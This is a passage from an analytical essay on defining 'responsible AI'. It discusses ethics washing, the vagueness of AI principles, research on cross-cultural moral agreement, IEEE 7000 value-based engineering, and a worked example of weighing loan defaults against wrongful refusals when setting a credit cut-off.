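The question of whose values count has three possible answers, the question of what is being judged has three, and each of the other questions has at least two, so the definition has at least 72 versions. A company that writes its own values and interprets the definition itself can choose among these versions after it has decided what to build.

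For example, the bank that wants to sell expensive loans before payday could assess only the model, which is accurate. It could use the board's values, which emphasise growth, and require only that the model not violate them. It could also cite a survey in which most of the public accepted lawful loans with clearly stated fees. Another bank might make any one of these choices in good faith. Together, the choices let the first bank approve a product that exploits people who are short of money, and advertise it as responsible AI.

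Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, made this charge against AI principles in general, arguing that companies could define terms such as "justice" to suit products and business goals they had already chosen. Even the oil and gas industry promoted its use of AI in the name of sustainability. Critics call this ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing, because a company gains a reputation for ethics, and perhaps delays regulation, without changing what it sells.

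Munn also called AI principles isolated, because the technology industry and computing degrees paid little attention to ethics, and toothless, because companies faced no penalty for ignoring them. As evidence, Munn cited interviews at five companies developing AI, where all the participants thought ethics was important but none said their development practices took it into account. Five companies are too few to represent an industry, and Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI work has become more routine since then.

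#### Why principles worked better in medicine

Vague principles don't always fail. Medicine's principles are vague too, and Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, asked why they have had more influence than those for AI. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical statements about AI, and many had adopted principles much like those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt identified four features of medicine that AI development lacked.

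Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to promote the patient's interests. AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders, whose interests may differ from those of the people their systems affect. Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, and has revised its standards after its worst failures, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazis' experiments on human beings. Hospitals have ethics committees and tested policies for turning principles into decisions. Mittelstadt wrote that signing an AI code "costs developers nothing". Doctors can lose their licence for misconduct, while a software developer whose professional body expels them can go on working.

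A phrase like "the patient's best interests" is no more precise than "shared morality". Doctors can use it because they have shared training and must answer to people outside their own hospital for how they interpret it. This suggests that the definition's wording matters less than who interprets it.

Mittelstadt and Munn wrote before the EU could fine companies for banned uses of AI and before the OECD published its guidance. "Toothless" no longer fits every use a company might make of AI in Europe. Yet the EU has postponed its duties on high-risk systems, and in September 2026 Sifakis still described responsible AI as a "mirage", complaining that large technology companies market responsibility as a feature of their products although much of the published guidance is "wishful thinking" in practice. A promise of fairness means little until the company says which kind, for whom and in what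 circumstances. If it promises accountability, it has to identify who answers for which decisions, and how.

Sifakis is promoting a remedy, a design for AI agents that would store their goals and norms in a form people could inspect. But the complaint doesn't depend on that design, and the fact that a critic could still make it after seven more years of guidance suggests that the guidance hasn't resolved the vagueness.

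Munn's word "useless" goes too far, however. Munn would prefer people to work on wider social injustice and on narrower matters such as accuracy and auditing. But an auditor needs to know which errors matter. The auditor can count the good borrowers a bank refuses and the bad ones it accepts, but has to appeal to a value to say which mistake is worse.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

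Defenders of loose moral language often point out that people can cooperate without agreeing on everything. The best-known form of this idea comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) that judges and citizens rely on "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they accept a rule or a result without agreeing on the principle behind it. People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and agree that a particular driver broke it, without sharing a theory of punishment.

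Sunstein's longer example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Its seven members couldn't agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved, and they had no evidence linking detailed differences in sentences to crime prevention. They gave up on finding a theory and based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

People can use the two-part definition without agreeing on what makes an action wrong. This answers the common objection that people will never agree. At the financial company that requires a human adviser for bereaved clients, one manager might support the rule out of compassion and another out of fear of lawsuits, but both can follow it and notice when someone breaks it.

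But people accept this definition as a general statement and disagree about cases, much as people who know that murder is wrong disagree about abortion. Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely specified" and notes that whoever applies them must then work out much of what they require. American legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing only that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", and have left the agencies to work out the details. That can work because an agency is separate from the businesses it regulates, whereas a company that fills in the details of this definition is regulating itself.

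The theory in Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) supports specific rules better than it supports the definition. Sunstein observes that people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more specific. A company whose managers can't agree on what "fit" means could likewise write a rule about bereaved clients.

#### Does vague wording win support?

A looser defence is that vague wording lets people with different views sign the same document. Dong and colleagues tested a version of this claim on four online discussions, one about ride-hailing apps in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They had AI models play 30 people with different views and judge how each statement applied to a range of cases. The statements that divided these simulated readers most did not win broader support from the two opposing groups of real participants.

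They also looked at a British experiment in which an AI system wrote statements meant to express common ground within small groups. They considered only groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal under discussion. Fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more were neutral or agreed slightly. The share who disagreed hardly changed. Vague wording seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

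The results are only correlations, and the simulated readers are an imperfect substitute for people. In a separate test on university speech policies, rankings based on simulated readers correlated at 0.48 with rankings based on human readers, where 1 would mean an identical order. Executives negotiating a statement of principles may also behave differently from members of the public voting online. Still, anyone who defends the definition's vagueness as necessary for broad agreement needs evidence that vagueness helps to produce it.

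### Concepts worth arguing about

The philosopher W. B. Gallie offered another defence in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He imagined a game like skittles with no scores or judges, in which the champions are the team that plays best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction. Each team's supporters call it the true champion and give good reasons, but no general principle can settle the dispute. The argument still has a point, because each team may improve by trying to win over the other's supporters.

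Gallie thought that art and democracy were concepts of this kind. Some people think democracy is mainly the power to remove a government, while others emphasise equal access to office or active participation. "Responsible" looks similar. People use it to praise an achievement that has several parts and changes with circumstances, and they rank the parts differently. Perhaps companies, regulators and campaigners will build better systems because they keep arguing about what the word requires.

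However, Gallie called his defence "conditional in the extreme". To distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, he required that the rivals all accept the authority of an original example, and that their competition would plausibly sustain or improve on it. Democrats, for instance, can look back to a long tradition of revolts against inequality. Responsible AI is too new to have such an example, and it is hard to name a system that BCG, the EU and Munn would all accept as a model. Fairness has a much longer history of campaigns and laws. Gallie's defence therefore works better for some of the moral terms people use in applying the definition than for the definition itself.

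Mittelstadt agrees that fairness and dignity are essentially contested, but worries that agreement on the words hides disagreement about what to do. The worry is justified when a company interprets the words in private. In Gallie's account, people who use a contested term know that others use it differently and have to defend their own use. But a bank that never publishes its interpretation of fairness doesn't have to defend it to anyone. Gallie also accepted that a contest could do too much harm, and with AI the harm may fall on a job applicant whom a system rejects while others are still arguing about what fairness requires.

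### Which gaps need a rule

Sunstein's argument covers disagreement about why a company should keep its promises or avoid harm. Gallie's covers disagreement about how to rank values such as fairness and accuracy, as long as the company publishes its ranking and outsiders can challenge it. Neither argument helps an engineer who doesn't know whether to assess a model or its use. For gaps like that, a company needs explicit rules. A bank might adopt these:

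- The values that count are the ones in the bank's published statement. Conduct that contradicts the statement is a breach, not evidence of a different value.
- A moral judgement counts as shared if most of the public hold it, or if most of the people the system affects do.
- A system fits if it violates neither the bank's values nor shared morality. It doesn't have to promote them.
- If the two conflict, shared morality takes priority.
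- The bank assesses each use of a model separately, and a named manager answers for each one.

Another bank could reasonably choose differently. What matters most is that it chooses before it knows which products will pass.

Borderline cases will remain, because words such as "harm" have no exact boundaries. Dong and colleagues cite research in which different interpreters of the same written principles for AI agreed only 73% of the time. Legal systems face the same problem, as He and colleagues point out, and limit it with precedents, appeals and agreed methods of interpretation. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to follow. These researchers applied two of these ideas to AI models that judge whether behaviour complies with a written rule, by rewriting ambiguous rules and, separately, telling the models how to interpret them. Each change made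 a panel of models significantly more consistent across 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots.

A bank could do something similar by recording its past decisions and letting an outside body review them. This would make its decisions more consistent but not necessarily better. Sunstein gives the example of a rule that nobody under 20 may work, which everyone would understand but would be neither just nor efficient. A bank's rules for AI could be just as clear and as bad, but its customers could at least identify the rule they objected to.

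## How far people agree about right and wrong

The two-part definition relies on shared morality to keep a company with bad values from qualifying as responsible. That works only if people agree on enough to rule some practices out. If everyone thinks fairness is good but nobody agrees what it requires, a bank can call almost any loan model fair.

People can agree about morality by accepting the same values, ranking those values in the same order, or reaching the same verdict on a particular case. Evidence of one kind of agreement is easy to mistake for evidence of another. Suppose two of a bank's customers value both fairness and privacy. One wants the bank to collect data on ethnicity so that it can test its loan model for bias. The other objects because they put privacy first. Even two customers who put fairness first could disagree about whether it is fair to refuse someone a loan because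 of their postcode. The bank most needs agreement on verdicts, because it can't decide whether to use the model from shared values or rankings alone.

### Do people accept the same values?

In 1947 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association wrote that what one society considers a human right, another may regard as antisocial. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested whether any values are universal. They think morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living and working together, so they predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property.

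The researchers searched an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of how particular societies live, for passages about morality in 60 societies across six regions of the world. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and a trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from sources published over a span of 300 years. Two of the researchers read them all, and a third person who did not know the hypothesis then read the 1,426 that looked relevant. They recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

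They found 962 such judgements, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance, although in seven other passages the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

This is strong evidence against the idea that moral values vary without limit, but it doesn't show that all 60 societies held all seven values. On average, the researchers found evidence of between four and five per society. They found respect for property in 54 societies and fair division in only nine, perhaps because ethnographers had not written about it. The method also made approval easy to find, since a passing mention of "property rights" was enough. A rule against stealing counted even if it protected only members of the thief's own group. A society could therefore be counted as holding a value while seeing nothing wrong with cheating outsiders, which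 matters for companies because their customers are often outsiders.

In one of the critical comments the journal printed alongside the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom suggested that people anywhere in the world would condemn you for punching a stranger in the face, yet the list of seven doesn't mention violence. Curry and colleagues replied that people judge harm by its context. Their theory predicts that people will condemn an unprovoked attack but approve of punishment and self-defence. This exchange matters more for AI than anything on the list, because people mostly fear harm from AI. Unfortunately, the researchers had not recorded attitudes to harm, so both sides could only offer predictions.

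Two other psychologists, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, pointed out that people favour whichever version of a value suits them. They cited an experiment in which two players shared their earnings after one had done three times as much work as the other. Both believed in fairness, but the player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer.

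#### The same words in AI guidelines

Reviews of AI ethics guidelines have also found that the same few principles recur but are interpreted differently. The best known is by Jobin and colleagues, who examined 84 sets of guidelines in 2019. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how two researchers independently labelled the ideas in each document and sorted 63 labels into 11 principles, of which transparency was the most common.

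In this sorting, the single principle of "justice and fairness" covers consistency, equality, diversity, access and redress, among other things. A bank can satisfy one of these and fail another, for example by scoring every applicant with the same formula but approving far fewer people from one town.

Other reviews differ even on the number of principles. According to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), a review of 22 guidelines found 22 principles, while a review of 200 guidelines found 17. The number evidently depends on how reviewers group the words. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found the principle of "Ethical AI Use" in 68 of 74 national strategies, but a government is unlikely to oppose that principle. It also found that explainability and reliability have appeared more often since 2020, which is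 more informative because a system can fail to be explainable or reliable. Even so, these guidelines and strategies show only what institutions are willing to publish.

### Do people rank them alike?

Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies ranked their values, but they had the impression that some put family above the wider group and others did the reverse. Even a single tradition can contain both views. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, noted that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi told sons to follow righteousness over their fathers.

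In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to choose the five most important of 12 values. After removing inattentive respondents, their sample included 516 people who roughly represented the US population and 140 people who worked on AI. Of the representative group, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The people who worked on AI were more likely than the representative group to choose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness.

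When the researchers then made the values conflict, all the groups put safety above both autonomy and transparency. But when a more accurate system would be less fair, the representative group split almost evenly. The answers also depended on what the system was for. Across the groups, people tended to put performance first in medical diagnosis and film recommendations, and fairness first in bank lending and advertising. One person can sensibly want accuracy from a doctor and fairness from a bank, so these differences don't necessarily show that people disagree. But they do mean that a company can't apply one public ranking of values to all its products.

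Politics explained some of the differences. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to put fairness above performance, and 52% of the practitioners were liberal, compared with 26% of the representative group. Most of the practitioners had answered an advertisement on Twitter, so they may not have been typical of their profession. The survey also predates ChatGPT and covers only one country.

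Carroll and colleagues later showed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia a series of paired AI systems and asked which they would prefer. Each system was advertised as having four of the 11 principles from the review by Jobin and colleagues. Each person imagined either a medical system, a system for assessing their loan application or an educational system. Overall, privacy mattered most, followed by fairness and transparency, while sustainability and solidarity mattered least. For the loan system, fairness mattered most.

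The countries differed most over privacy and avoiding harm. Australians gave both more weight than average, and Chinese participants gave both less. Participants were choosing between lists of good qualities and never had to accept a system that would hurt them, so this doesn't show that people in China don't mind harmful AI. The Chinese participants were also more likely to belong to a group, 47% of the whole sample, whose choices showed a slight preference for responsibility and hardly any among the other principles. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people trust institutions to look after ethics. They may equally have found the lists too abstract to care about, or clicked through them quickly.

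A much larger survey found more agreement by asking about a simpler choice. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. They chose proposals aimed at safety more often than those aimed at innovation, by 12 percentage points, and the gap was similar for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Participants in every country chose safety more often, although the difference in China was small enough to be due to chance.

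People agreed less about who should be in charge. Participants in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments to technology companies, those in Brazil slightly preferred the companies, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. The public in quite different countries leans towards safety, but a 12-point lead is far from consensus. The proposals also used "safety" as broadly as the guidelines use "fairness".

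### Do people reach the same verdict?

In 2016, researchers at MIT and elsewhere launched the Moral Machine, a website that collected far more moral judgments than anyone had before. Visitors were shown a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked whom the car should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported almost 40 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

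In each scenario, the car would either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The scenarios varied nine factors at once, which let the researchers estimate how much each one mattered on its own. The factors included the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Worldwide, people most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. None of the personal characteristics the researchers examined, such as age, sex, income and religion, reversed any of the preferences. But the preference for the young was far from unanimous. The young were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than the old, which means people spared the younger group about three times in four. The other quarter partly reflects cases where another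 factor, such as the number of victims, favoured the older group.

The researchers also compared 130 countries and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster included Latin America and France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. People in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference than others for humans over pets, and a stronger preference for women over men. Edmond Awad told MIT News that the main preferences were "to some degree universally agreed upon", but that their strength varied.

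Some of the variation was related to local conditions. People in countries with a wider gap between rich and poor were more willing to save a high-status person over a low-status one. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Perhaps they value the law as much as anyone else but have less reason to expect others to follow it.

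#### What the car experiment left out

Visitors to the site chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of any country, and the researchers warned policymakers not to treat the results as final. Bigman and Gray (2020) raised a more damaging objection in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, which is that someone who thinks a car should ignore a person's sex had no way to say so. They asked people in the US and UK a simpler version of the questions and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

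Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had biased the result, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had tried a harsher wording in a second study. Support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex. Awad's team also had unpublished data from more than 585,000 visitors who had set sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. These visitors still favoured the young, but they wanted the car to ignore social status, which had influenced their earlier decisions.

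People's judgements therefore depend on how researchers ask for them. Two reasonable surveys could give a company opposite answers about whether the public would accept its product, and the company would be tempted to cite the more convenient one.

The experiment also can't show how much people agree about easy cases, because every option it offered killed somebody. Participants weren't asked to judge a car that ran over a child when it could have stopped safely, and the three clusters probably wouldn't have differed much about that.

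#### Verdicts on AI that companies already use

Companies have trained many AI models on copyrighted work without the owners' permission. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, whether this should be allowed. Among the public, 90% opposed it and 4% approved, while 64% of practitioners opposed it and 31% approved. The exact figures are unreliable because the sample was small and recruited through mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange. But most people in both groups opposed a practice that is normal in the industry, which suggests that shared opposition may do little to stop a practice without enforcement.

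Even people with similar values disagree on broader questions about AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples of the World Values Survey, and sorted them into 11 groups by their general values, leaving out anything about AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same group.

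Moral verdicts may also depend on beliefs about facts. Deng and colleagues' review of industry practice describes research in which American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners expected it to narrow the income gap between regions. Both groups seem to have thought inequality was bad, but they had different inequalities in mind and disagreed about what the technology would do.

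### Are moral norms only local conventions?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) think it is a mistake to look for a shared morality. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they propose that AI systems should instead do what is appropriate in a particular setting. For example, a comedy-writing assistant should not behave like a customer-service representative, and a program that helps write fantasy games can describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten.

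In their theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because others have done it before. A convention can also govern what people approve and disapprove of. When strangers throughout a community routinely reward some behaviour or punish its opposite, the behaviour has become a norm. Some norms are explicit, such as laws, while others are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Norms vary between places and roles, change over time and are often arbitrary.

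Leibo and colleagues think societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts, even though their members go on wanting different things. They reject the idea that people want the same thing deep down and disagree only because they misunderstand each other. Searching for one set of values that everybody would endorse might end with one group imposing its values on the rest. If Leibo and colleagues are right, a company should ask what the people in each setting expect of its product, without assuming that those expectations will converge.

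This view fits the evidence on rankings well and explains why an AI model that seems polite in one country can seem evasive or rude in another. But it gives no obvious reason to expect the uniformity that Curry and colleagues found. If norms were mostly arbitrary, we would expect at least a few of the 60 societies to despise courage or disapprove of helping relatives. Leibo and colleagues could answer that many norms help people cooperate, so different societies tend to arrive at similar ones. That is a good answer, but it would mean accepting that some moral agreement is more than local habit.

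The theory's term "thick" for local norms comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who contrasted thick moralities with a thin one that different societies share. The thin morality mainly prohibits extreme wrongs, such as murder and torture, which people can recognise even in a country whose customs they barely understand.

There is some evidence for thin agreement of this kind. The supplement to the 60-society study by Curry and colleagues summarises older research in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated antisocial acts. People in the six countries broadly agreed on how far to tolerate each act, how much official punishment it deserved and how the acts compared. The research covers only six countries and is decades old, but it asked people to judge conduct rather than only asking which values they held.

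Thin agreement still leaves a lot to argue about. Nearly everyone accepts that harming people needs a justification, but societies accept different ones, including punishment, war and the public good. A government that uses AI to identify protesters will say it is preventing disorder, and a bank that charges poor customers more will say those customers are riskier. Under thin agreement, both must give a reason, but the agreement resolves the dispute only if hardly anybody would accept that reason.

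### Why agreement doesn't make a judgement right

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that shared norms can also keep bad behaviour going. For much of recorded history, people in many societies accepted slavery. Philosophers defended it, courts enforced it and respectable families lived off it. Hardly anyone now believes that wide agreement made slavery right in those societies, or that the first people to call for its abolition were wrong until they had persuaded enough of their neighbours.

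Slaveholders could even appeal to a value that people hold almost everywhere. Respect for property was the most widespread of the seven values in the 60-society study, but Curry and colleagues noticed that societies differed in who could own what, and that some allowed people to own each other. Helping a slave to escape counted as theft in those societies.

One reply is that there was never real agreement about slavery, because nobody asked the slaves. This is a good reason to give extra weight to the people a practice harms. For example, a survey in which most of the public accepts an AI hiring system is weak evidence of real agreement if the people the system rejects were too few to affect the total. But counting everyone isn't a complete solution, because people sometimes support customs that hurt them. In China, women who had suffered foot-binding often bound their daughters' feet.

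Agreement can still be evidence of what is right or wrong, as Donaldson and Dunfee held. If people with different religions, incomes and interests all condemn something, their judgement is less likely to reflect one group's prejudice or excuse its advantages. Acceptance of slavery was poor evidence partly because so many of the people whose opinions counted profited from it. For the same reason, an AI company should be suspicious of a consensus among its own staff and customers.

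There are sometimes good reasons to overrule the public. In 2017 a German government commission said that self-driving cars must not choose between victims by age or any other personal feature, although people around the world would rather spare the young. Awad and colleagues accept that public preferences need not decide policy. They add that a government that ignores this preference will have to explain why, and should expect anger the first time a car kills a child to save someone older. The commission may be right, but it needs an argument about the equal worth of people, which a survey cannot provide.

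### How much agreement the definition can use

The evidence suggests that people agree widely on values, to some extent on how to rank them, and much less on how to judge particular cases. People in very different societies approve of fairness, loyalty and respect for property, and in several countries they lean towards safety when it conflicts with other things they want from AI. On more specific questions, their views differ by country, politics, profession and the purpose of the system. They probably agree about particular cases mainly when the harm is serious and the excuse is poor.

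Almost any society would consider it wrong for a lender to use AI to find people who will misread its contracts. Shared morality is much less useful to the bank that can't treat applicants from its two towns equally in every sense, because its customers could all believe in fairness and still want different cut-offs.

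## Turning "do not harm health or finances" into rules for an AI system

Nearly everyone agrees that a company shouldn't damage people's health or finances without a very good reason. But an engineer can't test a loan model against that principle, because any bank that screens loan applicants will sometimes lend to people who can't repay and refuse people who could have. The principle only becomes useful when a company turns it into a value commitment, a promise specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company has broken it.

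### Six decisions

To get from the general agreement to a commitment, a company has to:

1. name who the system could harm
2. define the harm
3. set a tolerable level of it
4. choose a safeguard
5. choose a test of whether the safeguard works
6. name who answers for failure.

For the bank's loan model, the people to name include applicants and any partners who share their household bills, because a default can hurt both. The partners don't appear in the bank's data, so somebody has to think of including them.

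The harm is hard to define because the bank's repayment records show only part of it. Some borrowers keep up their payments by skipping meals, and developers will be tempted to count their loans as harmless because they were repaid. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses may lose money by borrowing from a more expensive lender, and the bank will have no repayment record for them.

The tolerable level can't be zero unless the bank stops lending. Suppose the bank accepts up to 4 in 100 new borrowers falling three payments behind in their first year. As safeguards, it sets a cut-off for the model's scores and checks that applicants could afford the payments after rent and food. As a test, it compares arrears with the limit every three months. It also phones a random sample of borrowers to ask how they are managing, which is the only part of the test likely to find people who are skipping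 meals. It makes the head of lending responsible for suspending the model if arrears exceed the limit.

The bank could now publish a commitment: "No more than 4 in 100 new borrowers will fall three payments behind in their first year. If more do, our head of lending will suspend the model and publish the figures." A journalist could catch the bank breaking this promise, but would find it almost impossible to show that the bank had broken a promise like "customers come first". But a rival could set the limit at 2 in 100, or count only complete defaults, and still be acting on the same moral agreement.

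### The IEEE 7000 standard

The engineering standard IEEE 7000 sets out a procedure for some of these decisions. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published it in 2021 after five years' work, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in November 2022. It grew out of Sarah Spiekermann's work on designing technology around human values. Engineers who follow it systematically find out which values and people a planned system would affect, which is called value elicitation. The standard's practical version, value-based engineering, has three stages.

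The team first works out what the system is for, where people will use it and who has a stake in it, including people who will never use it. It also checks whether the project is legally, socially and ethically feasible, and how much control the team will have over outside partners. For the loan model, the team should identify the borrower's partner as a stakeholder at this stage.

The team then looks at the system from several moral perspectives. The utilitarian perspective concerns benefits and harms, such as cheaper credit or unmanageable debt. Virtue ethics concerns effects on people's character. For example, loan officers who always defer to a score might stop exercising judgement. Duty ethics concerns principles the system might violate, such as honesty towards applicants. The team also considers the local culture, which matters if the bank serves people whose religion forbids interest.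 The team groups the effects by the value they concern and ranks the groups.

In the last stage, the team turns the ranked values into "ethical value requirements", which can be technical or organisational. If debt advisers had reported that applicants were too ashamed to ask why the bank refused them, the team might classify this as a matter of dignity and require every refusal letter to give the main reason in plain words. Anyone who later wants to remove that explanation from the letter can trace it back to the debt advisers' concern. For a low-risk system, the team derives detailed requirements from an analysis of possible threats, while a high-risk system needs a fuller impact assessment.

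The procedure is good at finding people and harms that a team would otherwise miss, but it helps less with deciding how much harm is tolerable. The team has to rank the values itself, and the moral perspectives can conflict. A utilitarian might accept some extra defaults for the sake of many more good loans, while someone who starts from duty might object to any loan that the bank expects to ruin the borrower. The team can still conclude that the company shouldn't build the system, since one principle of value-based engineering is a willingness to give up an investment if the team can't resolve the ethical problems.

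The City of Vienna announced in October 2024 that it would use the method to improve its web portal for residents, and a training provider has used it to assess new business software. These cases show that organisations can follow the procedure, but not that their systems do less harm as a result.

### How companies drew the line in practice

Before the standard existed, even companies with ethics programmes mostly worked much less formally. Between 2017 and 2019, Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues interviewed and surveyed people who managed data and AI ethics in business, and their advisers (*Business Data Ethics*, 2024). They wanted to know how companies decided about uses of data that were legal but might still hurt or offend people. For example, a company might infer that someone is at high risk of heart disease and therefore refuse them a loan.

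The researchers expected to hear about the many published sets of principles. But of the 14 interviewees who worked for companies, only three mentioned formal principles when they explained how their companies made decisions. The other 11 described informal tests:

- A privacy professional at a technology company used an "ear test", which meant listening to a proposal and asking whether it sounded like a bad idea.
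- Another interviewee asked whether people found a project creepy, and whether they wanted to live in the world it would create.
- A privacy officer asked, "Would my mother think this is okay?" and whether they would want it to happen to their own child.
- Some companies had a "newspaper test" or a "grandmother test". One version of the latter was to ask engineers whether a grandmother would have expected the company to use her data in this way when she agreed to its collection.

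Hirsch and colleagues see two ideas behind these tests. One is to stay within the expectations of customers, regulators and other important groups. The other is the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated.

The interviewees had practical reasons for working like this. One did not want to "turn everybody into a pointy headed philosopher" and feared projects would get stuck. Few ethics managers had the training to apply moral theory. Of the 22 who answered a survey question about their training, one had a degree in ethics and 12 had law degrees. Hirsch and colleagues suspect the main reason was that companies ran these programmes to protect their reputations and avoid regulation, and a test based on people's expectations suits that purpose.

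Such tests are better at catching surprising uses of data than harmful ones. Most people would find it creepy if a lender guessed that they had heart disease, but not if its cut-off for approving loans was slightly too generous, which could put many more people in debt. The Golden Rule also depends on who is applying it. A well-paid data scientist who asks whether they would want a loan may imagine a borrower who can easily recover from a missed payment.

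#### Thirty-four pages of questions

Turning principles into rules in advance can fail too. One Silicon Valley company had a short set of principles, including never to support work that repressed speech. Its staff had to decide whether helping European police to prosecute hate speech would count as repressing speech. They tried to turn the principles into a list of questions they could reuse for any project, but gave up when the list reached 34 pages.

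A manager at a large healthcare company wanted to go beyond asking whether something felt right, and started from the principles of medical ethics. Data scientists wouldn't know what to do with a word like "autonomy", so the manager translated it into respect for the person behind the data, and then into empathy. The questions staff ended up with included "Do you feel right about what you're doing?", the kind of test the manager had wanted to replace.

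Two approaches seem to have worked better. Some companies ruled out particular actions entirely. One retailer refused to accept codes for customers' ethnicity from other companies, and some businesses would not sell customer data to the government. These are value commitments, because an employee would know when the company had broken one. The healthcare company and a pharmaceutical company stored their past decisions and used them as precedents. At the pharmaceutical company, an employee whose project fell into a grey area consulted a trained colleague, whose answer became part of the rules for the next person. The Silicon Valley company couldn't do this, because it didn't reliably record its decisions and its staff changed too often to remember them.

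Following precedent can also repeat a mistake. If the first decision about a loan product was based on someone's gut feeling, later decisions that follow it may be based on that feeling too.

The study is small and predates ChatGPT. Its interviewees worked on data ethics before most companies had anyone in that job, so ordinary companies were probably even less systematic. Facebook helped fund the research and industry groups distributed the survey, but neither fact makes it likely that the researchers exaggerated how informal the companies were.

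### How many wrongful refusals are as bad as one default?

None of the informal tests would help the bank set its cut-off. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans of the same size. If the bank lent to all of them, 900 would repay and 100 would default.

The bank has two models. The strict model approves 600 applicants, of whom 580 repay and 20 default, and refuses 320 who would have repaid. The lenient model approves 900 applicants, of whom 830 repay and 70 default, and refuses 70 who would have repaid.

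Compared with the strict model, the lenient one gives loans to 250 more people who repay and 50 more who default. Both defaults and wrongful refusals are financial harms, so the bank can't choose a model just by aiming to avoid harm. It needs to know how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one default. If that number is w, the strict model causes 320 + 20w of harm and the lenient one causes 70 + 70w, measured in wrongful refusals. The two are equal when 250 = 50w, or w = 5.

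| w | Harm from the strict model | Harm from the lenient model | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 140 | Lenient |
| 3 | 380 | 280 | Lenient |
| 5 | 420 | 420 | Neither |
| 8 | 480 | 630 | Strict |
| 20 | 720 | 1,470 | Strict |

People who agree that financial harm is bad can still disagree about w. One person might choose 20 because they are thinking of a family that loses its car after a default, while another might choose 3 because they are thinking of a refused applicant who can't take a job because they can't buy a car.

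A team can also set w without noticing. Data scientists might reasonably choose the model that makes fewer mistakes, which here is the lenient one, with 140 mistakes to the strict model's 340. But this treats a default as no worse than a wrongful refusal, which sets w to 1. Few people at the bank would defend that value if asked.

The bank's accounts can also hide the choice. Suppose the bank earns £300 on each loan a customer repays and loses £1,200 on each default. The lenient model brings in £75,000 more from good loans and loses £60,000 more on bad ones, so it is £15,000 more profitable. This calculation weighs a default at four times a lost customer, but it counts only the bank's losses, not the borrower's damaged credit record and sleepless nights. If the bank believes w is 8, it has to use the strict model and give up the £15,000.

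#### What a cut-off implies

Most banks can set the cut-off anywhere, rather than choosing between two ready-made models. Suppose the model estimates that an applicant will default with probability p, and that a default does w times as much harm as refusing someone who would have repaid. The expected harm is then pw if the bank approves the loan and 1 − p if it refuses. Approval does less expected harm when pw is smaller than 1 − p, which is when p is below 1/(1 + w).

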